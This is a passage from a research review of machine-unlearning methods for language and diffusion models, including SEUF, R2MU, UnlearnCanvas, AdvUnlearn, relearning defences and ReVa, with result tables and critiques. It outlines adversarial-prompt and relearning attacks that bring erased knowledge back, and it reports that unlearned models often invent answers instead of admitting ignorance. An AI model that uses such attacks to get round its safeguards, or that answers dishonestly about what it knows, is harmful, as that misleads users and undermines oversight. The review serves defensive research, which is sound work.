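The sign is plus for the forget set and minus for the retain set. Here m is a running average of the gradient, h is the curvature estimate, and ϵ prevents division by zero. Clipping stops any weight from moving by more than the learning rate η. With γ = 0.04, as in the experiments, and m = 0.01, a weight with a curvature of 1 moves by 0.25η. A weight with a curvature of 0.1 would move by 2.5η, but clipping limits this to η.

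The main test was TOFU, a benchmark of profiles of invented authors. Jia and colleagues took a version of LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on the profiles and tried to remove what it had learned about 20 of the authors. They tested three unlearning objectives, each with both Sophia and AdamW, a standard first-order optimizer. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Preference optimization trains the model to give refusals such as "I'm not sure". Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the original answers as examples to avoid.

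| Objective | Optimizer | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | World facts (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 85.25 | 85.75 | 86.32 | – |
| Gradient difference | AdamW | 72.75 | 76.50 | 79.49 | 30 |
| Gradient difference | Sophia | 10.25 | 72.25 | 82.05 | 30 |
| Preference optimization | AdamW | 37.00 | 82.75 | 84.62 | 30 |
| Preference optimization | Sophia | 28.75 | 82.75 | 86.32 | 31 |
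| NPO | AdamW | 16.00 | 80.75 | 82.91 | 32 |
| NPO | Sophia | 16.00 | 81.25 | 85.47 | 35 |

Sophia's benefit depended heavily on the objective. It greatly improved gradient difference, but with NPO it left forget accuracy unchanged and slightly improved the other metrics. Single-step influence unlearning hardly worked, with a forget accuracy of 84.25%. Sophia also reduced copying from the Harry Potter books. In a test on toxic text, it helped LLaMA2-7B with preference optimization but had almost no effect with gradient difference.

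A model can also have low forget accuracy and still behave oddly. When asked about a forgotten author, the model unlearned with gradient difference and Sophia printed a row of brackets. It still got a perfect score for "forget quality", because any statistical difference between answers about forgotten and retained authors raises that score. A model that had never seen the profiles would probably answer in normal sentences. The profiles were added through fine-tuning, so a reference model without the 20 authors would have taken little compute to make, but the comparison does not include one.

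The results are weaker evidence that second-order information itself helps. Sophia estimated curvature from squared gradients, which AdamW also uses to scale its steps, though in a different way. The trials therefore compare two optimizers without isolating the effect of curvature. *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?* reports that Newton-type unlearning degrades when the Hessian is nearly singular, which is common in trained networks.

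### SEUF: unlearning a single expert

Zhang's internship at Cisco was on mixture-of-experts models. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four existing unlearning methods on two such models and found much larger losses of general ability than in ordinary language models. Haomin Zhuang and Zhang were joint first authors of the paper, which appeared at ACL 2025.

In each expert layer of these models, a router scores the experts for every token (a word or part of one) and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Most tokens on a narrow topic go to the same few experts, about 6 to 9 of 64 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. During unlearning, the router gradually sends the forget set to other experts. The forget loss falls, but training damages unrelated experts and misses the ones that hold the knowledge. Freezing the routers does not prevent this, because their input comes from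 earlier layers that are still changing. *GRIP* (2026) later proposed measuring such shifts on the retain set by the overlap between the experts chosen before and after unlearning.

SEUF first runs a sample of the forget set through the model and records each expert's average router score, its affinity:

sᵢ = (1/Z) Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) Σₜ gᵢ,ₜ

Here Z is the number of texts, Lⱼ is the length of text j, and gᵢ,ₜ is expert i's score for token t, or zero if the router did not choose that expert. SEUF picks the expert with the highest affinity and freezes everything except that expert and its router. It then adds an anchor loss, ‖g − a‖², to the usual objective, where the vector a is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the rest. If the first of three experts is the target, router scores of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) give a loss of 0.26. A shift to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) raises the loss to 1.14, so training pushes the router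 back towards the target.

Using one expert achieved a similar level of forgetting to using several, and preserved more general accuracy. DeepSeek's accuracy was 51.0% with one expert, 46.5% with six from the same layer and 28.5% with three from different layers. The choice of expert mattered less than the theory suggests. Experts with less than half the top affinity did almost as well, and accuracy dropped sharply only much further down the ranking.

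The reported gains are up to 5 points in forgetting and 35 in general accuracy. The 35-point gain comes from Qwen1.5-MoE on RWKU, a test of forgetting real-world knowledge, where SEUF raised general accuracy from 24.2% to 59.8%, about the level of the original model. But accuracy on the forgotten material also rose, from 2.0% to 7.2%, so some of the benefit came from forgetting less. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the same combination improved both measures, raising general accuracy from 35.6% to 53.5% and lowering accuracy on the hazardous material from 26.1% to 25.4%, close to chance.

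SEUF changed 0.06% of the weights in Qwen and DeepSeek. In Mixtral, whose experts are larger, it changed 0.41%, more than the 0.26% that the standard method LoRA trains. In one attack, 400 optimized prompts failed to bring back the forgotten knowledge. Zhuang and colleagues left out larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 because of the computing power required.

### R2MU: removing knowledge from reasoning

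Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, or trace, before they answer. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (EMNLP 2025), Changsheng Wang, Chongyu Fan and colleagues found that removed knowledge can also appear in this trace. Wang and Fan were joint first authors, and Zhang was third author.

They first tried representation misdirection (RMU), a standard method for removing hazardous knowledge. RMU pushes the model's internal representations of forget-set text towards a fixed, scaled random vector and holds its representations of the retain set in place. On an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it cut the share of correct WMDP answers from 61.8% to 30.7%. But 19.7% of the reasoning traces still contained relevant facts, ruled out wrong options or pointed to the right answer, as judged by OpenAI's o3-mini. Forcing the model to begin with an empty trace lowered this only to 18.9%.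 Penalizing words such as "wait", which often introduce another step of reasoning, hardly helped either.

R2MU applies the same misdirection to the traces. It splits each forget-set text into N pieces and adds a marker that prompts the model to reason about each piece. It then pushes the representations of the resulting traces rᵢ towards the random vector:

ℓ_unthink = E_{D_f}[ (1/N) Σᵢ ‖M_θ(rᵢ) − c·u‖² ]

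On its own, this can destroy the model's ability to reason, so a further term, ℓ_CoT, keeps the representations of worked mathematics solutions close to those in the original model. The full objective is ℓ_RMU + α ℓ_unthink + β ℓ_CoT.

In the results below, reasoning is the average accuracy on two mathematics tests and one of graduate-level science, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge. All figures are percentages:

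| Model | Method | Leaking traces | Correct WMDP answers | Reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Original | 72.49 | 61.82 | 52.74 | 53.00 |
| 8B | RMU | 19.71 | 30.71 | 49.47 | 46.00 |
| 8B | R2MU without ℓ_CoT | 1.02 | 32.44 | 0.00 | 45.55 |
| 8B | R2MU | 1.02 | 30.87 | 52.63 | 46.36 |
| 14B | Original | 86.46 | 75.73 | 65.71 | 73.35 |
| 14B | RMU | 31.18 | 30.64 | 48.88 | 68.22 |
| 14B | R2MU without ℓ_CoT | 0.79 | 31.04 | 16.86 | 68.23 |
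| 14B | R2MU | 0.00 | 30.71 | 63.00 | 68.44 |

R2MU nearly eliminated the leaks and kept most of the reasoning ability, though general knowledge fell by 5 to 7 points. In a separate test with safety data, it raised the 8B model's average rate of safe responses to harmful prompts from 51.7% to 84.0%, compared with 63.6% for RMU.

The leak measure counts an irrelevant trace as a success, so a model that rambles whenever a forgotten topic comes up can score perfectly. *REDaCT* (2026) tested a method that also protects reasoning with a loss on mathematics data. On 95–100% of forget-set questions, the model often failed to produce a complete, coherent trace. Suppressing a trace may not remove the knowledge. In one run reported in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), an unlearned model answered with near-perfect accuracy once the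 researchers suppressed its trace, though the audit did not cover R2MU.

*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that models that take in images also had severe leaks in their reasoning traces after standard unlearning. A method designed for text-only reasoning models did little to reduce these leaks. Wang and colleagues did not test whether adversarial prompts or further training could restore what R2MU had removed.

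## Tests of whether unlearning works and lasts

Most trials of SalUn, SOUL and similar methods scored a model soon after unlearning. Zhang has also worked on tests for hidden damage to the rest of the model and on ways to stop the removed material from coming back.

### UnlearnCanvas

Early papers on concept erasure each chose their own small set of targets, so their results were hard to compare. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten methods and found that none of the original papers had measured how removing a style affected the rest of a model's output. One obstacle was that real painting styles are hard to classify reliably. A classifier trained on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, correctly identified the style of 85.4% of test paintings but only 56.7% of images from a generator fine-tuned on the same collection. Yihua Zhang was first author of the paper,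 which appeared in the NeurIPS 2024 datasets track.

The dataset starts from 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object. A commercial photo editor redrew every photograph in 60 styles, giving 24,000 images, each labeled by style and object. The styles are uniform enough for a classifier to recognize 98% of them in generated images. That makes scoring reliable, but a real painter's style varies more, so a method that scores well may not remove the style at issue in a copyright dispute.

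To test a method, researchers fine-tune Stable Diffusion on the dataset, remove one style or object, generate images from many prompts and run a classifier on them. This gives three main scores:

- **Unlearning accuracy:** the percentage of images prompted with the removed concept that the classifier does not assign to it.
- **In-domain retention:** the percentage of correct images for other concepts of the same kind, such as other styles after the removal of Van Gogh's.
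- **Cross-domain retention:** the percentage of correct images for concepts of the other kind, such as dogs and horses after the removal of Van Gogh's style.

Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods, averaging over all the targets (figures in percent):

| Method | Styles: unlearning | Styles: in-domain | Styles: cross-domain | Objects: unlearning | Objects: in-domain | Objects: cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
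| ESD | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.48 | 56.77 | 46.60 | 45.64 | 90.63 | 73.46 |
| UCE | 98.40 | 60.22 | 47.71 | 94.31 | 39.35 | 34.67 |
| Ablating Concepts | 60.82 | 96.01 | 92.70 | 46.67 | 90.11 | 81.97 |
| SalUn | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 |
| SEOT | 56.90 | 94.68 | 84.31 | 23.25 | 95.57 | 82.71 |
| SPM | 60.94 | 92.39 | 84.33 | 71.25 | 90.79 | 81.65 |
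| EraseDiff | 92.42 | 73.91 | 98.93 | 86.67 | 94.03 | 48.48 |
| ScissorHands | 95.84 | 80.42 | 43.27 | 80.73 | 81.15 | 67.99 |

The ranking depends heavily on the measure. UCE was best at removing objects and worst at keeping everything else. SalUn was sixth at removing styles but had the best retention after removing objects. The paper concludes that cross-domain retention is harder than in-domain retention, and 14 of the 18 comparisons support this. The exceptions are SalUn when removing either styles or objects, and ESD and EraseDiff when removing styles.

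A high unlearning accuracy can also come from spoiled images. After ESD removed an object, prompts for it often produced pictures with no clear object, which the classifier labelled "sea" or "trees". SalUn's images usually showed some other object.

Harder tests exposed more weaknesses. When the target was a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, ESD removed it 91.42% of the time, but only 4.88% of images of other objects in that style came out right afterward. When the researchers removed six styles one after another, earlier styles began to return. UCE's average retention fell from 81.42% to 29.38% at the second removal. Under adversarial prompts, every method's unlearning accuracy dropped below 60%. *To Generate or Not?*, the 2024 study Zhang co-wrote, also found that attackers could make unlearned diffusion models generate erased content.

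Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists 15 methods or variants for removing objects, and only one has a higher average over the three scores (95.33%) than SalUn (94.28%). This supports SalUn less than it seems to, because the paper's figures for the nine original methods match those in UnlearnCanvas to the last digit and were probably copied from it. The team behind the original comparison also included several of SalUn's authors.

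Versions of the test differ too. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes a protocol with 51 styles instead of 60. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) argues that retention tests should include concepts that were not used in the unlearning, since a method can protect the concepts it trains on and still damage others. Harmful content needs separate tests, and *eval-unlearn* (2026) provides some for nudity and violence.

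### AdvUnlearn

The group's defence against adversarial prompts brings adversarial training to concept erasure. Yimeng Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, called it AdvUnlearn. Yihua Zhang was fourth author of the paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2024. The method is another bilevel problem:

- **Upper problem (unlearning):** min over θ of ℓ_u(θ, c\*)
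- **Lower problem (attack):** c\* = argmin over c′ near cₑ of ℓ_atk(θ, c′)

Here cₑ is the prompt for the erased concept, and c\* is the nearby prompt that comes closest to bringing the concept back. Training alternates between 30 steps of improving the attack and one update to the model.

The unlearning loss comes from ESD, which pushes the model's noise predictions for a prompt away from the erased concept. Adding attacks to ESD made it more robust but spoiled ordinary images. The researchers therefore added a term that ties the model to the original, θₒ, on harmless prompts c̃:

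ℓ_u(θ, c\*) = ℓ_ESD(θ, c\*) + γ E[ ‖ε_θ(xₜ | c̃) − ε_θₒ(xₜ | c̃)‖² ]

The harmless prompts are 243 phrases of the form "a photo of [object]". A language model first filtered out any related to the erased concept.

AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder, which turns the prompt into the numbers that guide the U-Net, the network that predicts noise. Earlier methods usually changed the U-Net itself. The text encoder is smaller, so it trains faster, and other diffusion models can reuse it. The table gives results for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID measures the statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

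| Method | Part trained | Successful attacks (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with attacks, no retain term | U-Net | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

Both choices were necessary. Without the retain term, a model can resist attacks only because it no longer generates good images, as ESD's text-encoder result suggests. SalUn resisted attempts to elicit nudity better than AdvUnlearn, but its FID was 33.62. With AdvUnlearn, attacks succeeded 2% of the time for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches, compared with 36% and 60% for ESD.

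Reusing the trained encoder worked well in the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, where 16.20% of attacks succeeded, but less well in DreamShaper, a more distant model, where 61.27% did. AdvUnlearn was also weaker against an attack that works on the prompt's numerical form and so is not limited to real words. That attack succeeded 39.44% of the time for nudity and 28% for Van Gogh's style. A version with a one-step attack, the same shortcut as in Fast-AT, cut the time per update from 78.57 to 12.13 seconds but raised the attack success rate for nudity from 21.13% to 28.87%.

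### Erased concepts that return after ordinary fine-tuning

Erasure can also fail without an attacker. In *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024), a team at MIT erased concepts from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned it on other, harmless images of the same kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained the model on pictures of different celebrities. They tested seven erasure methods, including SalUn but not AdvUnlearn.

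Most of the erasure did not last. With ESD, the share of prompts for erased celebrities that produced a recognizable likeness rose from 14.4% to 95.0% after fine-tuning. With SalUn, it rose from 36.3% to 93.9%. For three kinds of erased object, EraseDiff's rate rose from 0.2% to 99.5%. SalUn had hardly removed those objects even before fine-tuning (83.1% before, 91.3% after), a much weaker result than in its own paper and in UnlearnCanvas.

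UCE was the most durable method, with the celebrity figure rising only from 0.1% to 0.4%. Yet when Yimeng Zhang and colleagues attacked a model from which UCE had removed Van Gogh's style, 96% of the attacks succeeded. Resisting fine-tuning is evidently different from resisting adversarial prompts, so AdvUnlearn's good results against prompts are little evidence of how well it would survive fine-tuning.

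Suriyakumar and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear diffusion model and proved that some of what was unlearned must return whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap at all with the directions in weight space that unlearning changed. Real diffusion models are not linear, but the result helps explain how fine-tuning on unrelated images could bring back unlearned content.

### Three defences against relearning in language models

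Language models have the same weakness. In a relearning attack, someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on a few examples from the forget set. Zhang co-wrote three papers in 2025 on defending against this attack, each changing a different part of training.

#### Sharpness-aware minimization

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treated the attack as a small change δ to the model's weights. Chongyu Fan and Jinghan Jia were joint first authors, and Zhang was third. Their objective is adversarial training with the attack moved from the input to the weights:

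min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ; D_f) ] + λ ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

This has the form of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing technique that looks for weights where the loss stays low throughout the neighbourhood. A straight-line approximation gives the worst change directly:

δ\* = ρ ∇ℓ_f / ‖∇ℓ_f‖₂

If ρ = 0.01, as in the experiments, and the gradient is (3, 4), then δ\* is (0.006, 0.008) and the forget loss rises by about 0.05. To first order, this rise equals ρ‖∇ℓ_f‖₂, which SAM adds to the loss as a penalty. The penalty favours flat regions, where a small change to the weights does little to undo the unlearning.

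The main test removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open language model, using the WMDP questions. Forget quality is 1 minus the model's accuracy on them, so guessing among four options gives 0.75. NPO alone reached 0.74, but one pass through 20 forget-set examples lowered this to 0.57, and 60 examples lowered it to 0.37, about the level before unlearning. With SAM, the scores after relearning were 0.70 and 0.45, so it protected well against relearning from 20 examples but much less against 60. SAM also slightly lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 0.44 to 0.42. In tests on Harry Potter books and BBC news articles from the MUSE benchmark, SAM again reduced what relearning recovered.

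#### Invariance-regularized unlearning

SAM's defence assumes that the danger comes from small weight changes that directly reverse the forgetting. Changsheng Wang, Zhang and colleagues considered ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated tasks in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2025), on which Zhang was second author. Their method, ILU, adds the penalty from invariant risk minimization to the unlearning loss, with a fine-tuning dataset as the training environment. The penalty is small when the model is already near a stationary point for that dataset's task, and keeping it small is meant to make later fine-tuning disturb the unlearning less. One dataset of school mathematics problems, GSM8K, was enough, and adding two more gave no further benefit.

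Wang and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on six tasks, including news classification and paraphrase detection. RMU's forget quality started at 0.68 but averaged 0.42 during fine-tuning. Adding ILU raised that average to 0.65 and left accuracy on the new tasks almost unchanged (82.32% against 82.43%). The gain with NPO was smaller, from 0.47 to 0.56. On LLaMA-3-8B, ILU and TAR, a defence that simulates tampering during training, both scored 0.70, but ILU took about two hours compared with more than five days for TAR.

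SAM did better than ILU when the attacker had forget-set data. After relearning on 60 examples, RMU's forget quality was 0.60 with SAM, 0.54 with ILU and 0.36 with neither. These figures are comparable within the paper but not with those of Fan and colleagues, because NPO started at 0.52 here and 0.74 in their work, on the same model and benchmark.

The paper's explanation for ILU's success is less convincing than its results. Fine-tuning an NPO model moved its weights partly back along the path of unlearning (a cosine of −0.41), while fine-tuning an ILU model moved them nearly at right angles to that path (0.09). But the weights after ILU also moved more in the direction of ordinary fine-tuning (a cosine of 0.36, against 0.16 for NPO), which is a bad sign by the paper's own criteria.

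#### Simpler optimizers

In *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025), Yicheng Lang (first author), Zhang (second author) and colleagues changed the optimizer but kept the objective the same. They ranked optimizers by how much information each uses, from second-order methods down to zeroth-order ones, and found that optimizers using less information often produced forgetting that lasted better. One possible reason is that a zeroth-order gradient estimate averages the loss over random changes to the weights, so training favours solutions that tolerate such changes.

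Zeroth-order training alone forgot less thoroughly at first. The paper's hybrid method alternates equal blocks of Adam and zeroth-order steps, usually 20 of each, and ends with a zeroth-order block. The table shows NPO's results on MUSE. "Text" measures word-for-word memory of the forget set after the weights are compressed to 4 bits, which can accidentally undo unlearning. "Facts" and "retained" measure knowledge of the forget and retain sets, respectively, after 100 steps of relearning. Lower is better for "text" and "facts".

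| Optimizer | Books: text | Books: facts | Books: retained | News: text | News: facts | News: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 48.5 | 34.8 | 51.0 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| Adam using only gradient signs | 30.7 | 25.8 | 52.5 | 14.4 | 35.3 | 41.4 |
| SAM | 30.0 | 22.5 | 46.0 | 19.5 | 47.6 | 42.0 |
| Zeroth-order | 16.2 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 17.3 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 38.5 | 8.4 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

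The hybrid's zeros on the books are striking, but they are probably due in part to general damage. After relearning, the zeroth-order and hybrid models also scored lower on the knowledge they were supposed to keep. Before any relearning, the hybrid books model scored 28.4% on HellaSwag and 23.5% on ARC-Challenge, two general tests on which guessing gives about 25%. The original model scored 50.0% and 37.3%. The news results are more modest but more persuasive, because the hybrid's general ability stayed close to Adam's. The hybrid also took less time than SAM on the books, 21.9 minutes compared with 35.9.

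These findings complicate SOUL's case for second-order optimizers. With NPO on MUSE, the second-order optimizer Sophia initially produced about as much forgetting as Adam, but that forgetting was the least robust to 4-bit compression. This does not contradict SOUL's results, which measured forgetting immediately after unlearning. The comparison also does not show whether Sophia's much larger gain with gradient difference would survive compression.

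### Honesty after unlearning

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, ACL 2026), on which Zhang was third author, studied how a model responds when asked about knowledge it has lost. The paper defines honest unlearning in two parts. The model should stay useful and honest about what it retains. It should also lose the target knowledge, admit that it does not know, and keep to that answer when the user rephrases or repeats the question.

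None of the nine methods tested met this standard. They failed in different ways:

- **Training on refusals.** The one method of this kind, IDK+AP, often replied "I don't know" but still chose the right answer in multiple-choice tests, so much of the knowledge was still there.
- **Scrambling internal representations.** RMU and two similar methods forgot well but tended to invent answers. RMU refused only 1.36% of questions about the removed material.
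- **Raising the loss on the forget set.** NPO and four related methods, two of which used SAM, badly damaged general ability and often produced strings of repeated symbols.

Such models can easily appear honest on a multiple-choice test. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as option E, and models trained with the loss-raising methods often chose it. But they chose E about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, the model trained with NPO chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

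The proposed remedy, ReVa, starts from a model that RMU or a similar method has already unlearned. It records the model's internal state on 20 prompts that the model refuses, and extracts a refusal direction r. It then trains the model so that forget-set text produces that state instead of a random one:

ℓ_ReVa = E_{D_f}[ (1/L) Σₜ ‖M_θ(t) − c·r‖² ]

M_θ(t) is the internal representation of token t, L is the length of the text and c sets the scale. Applied after RMU, ReVa raised the initial refusal rate to 60.86%, and the model refused 45.42% of questions both at first and on a follow-up. Ordinary refusal training after RMU gave a similar initial rate, 63.41%, but the model refused only 26.17% of questions both times. ReVa did best after BLUR, a method related to RMU, with the model refusing 63.00% of questions both times.

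After ReVa, models still failed to give a stable refusal on more than a third of questions. A model trained with ReVa after RMU chose "I don't know" on only 7.18% of multiple-choice questions, slightly less often than with RMU alone. Because ReVa trains the refusal directly, a stable refusal is only indirect evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. All the unlearning tests used hazardous biology questions from WMDP, and Gu and colleagues did not test whether ReVa's refusals survive relearning.
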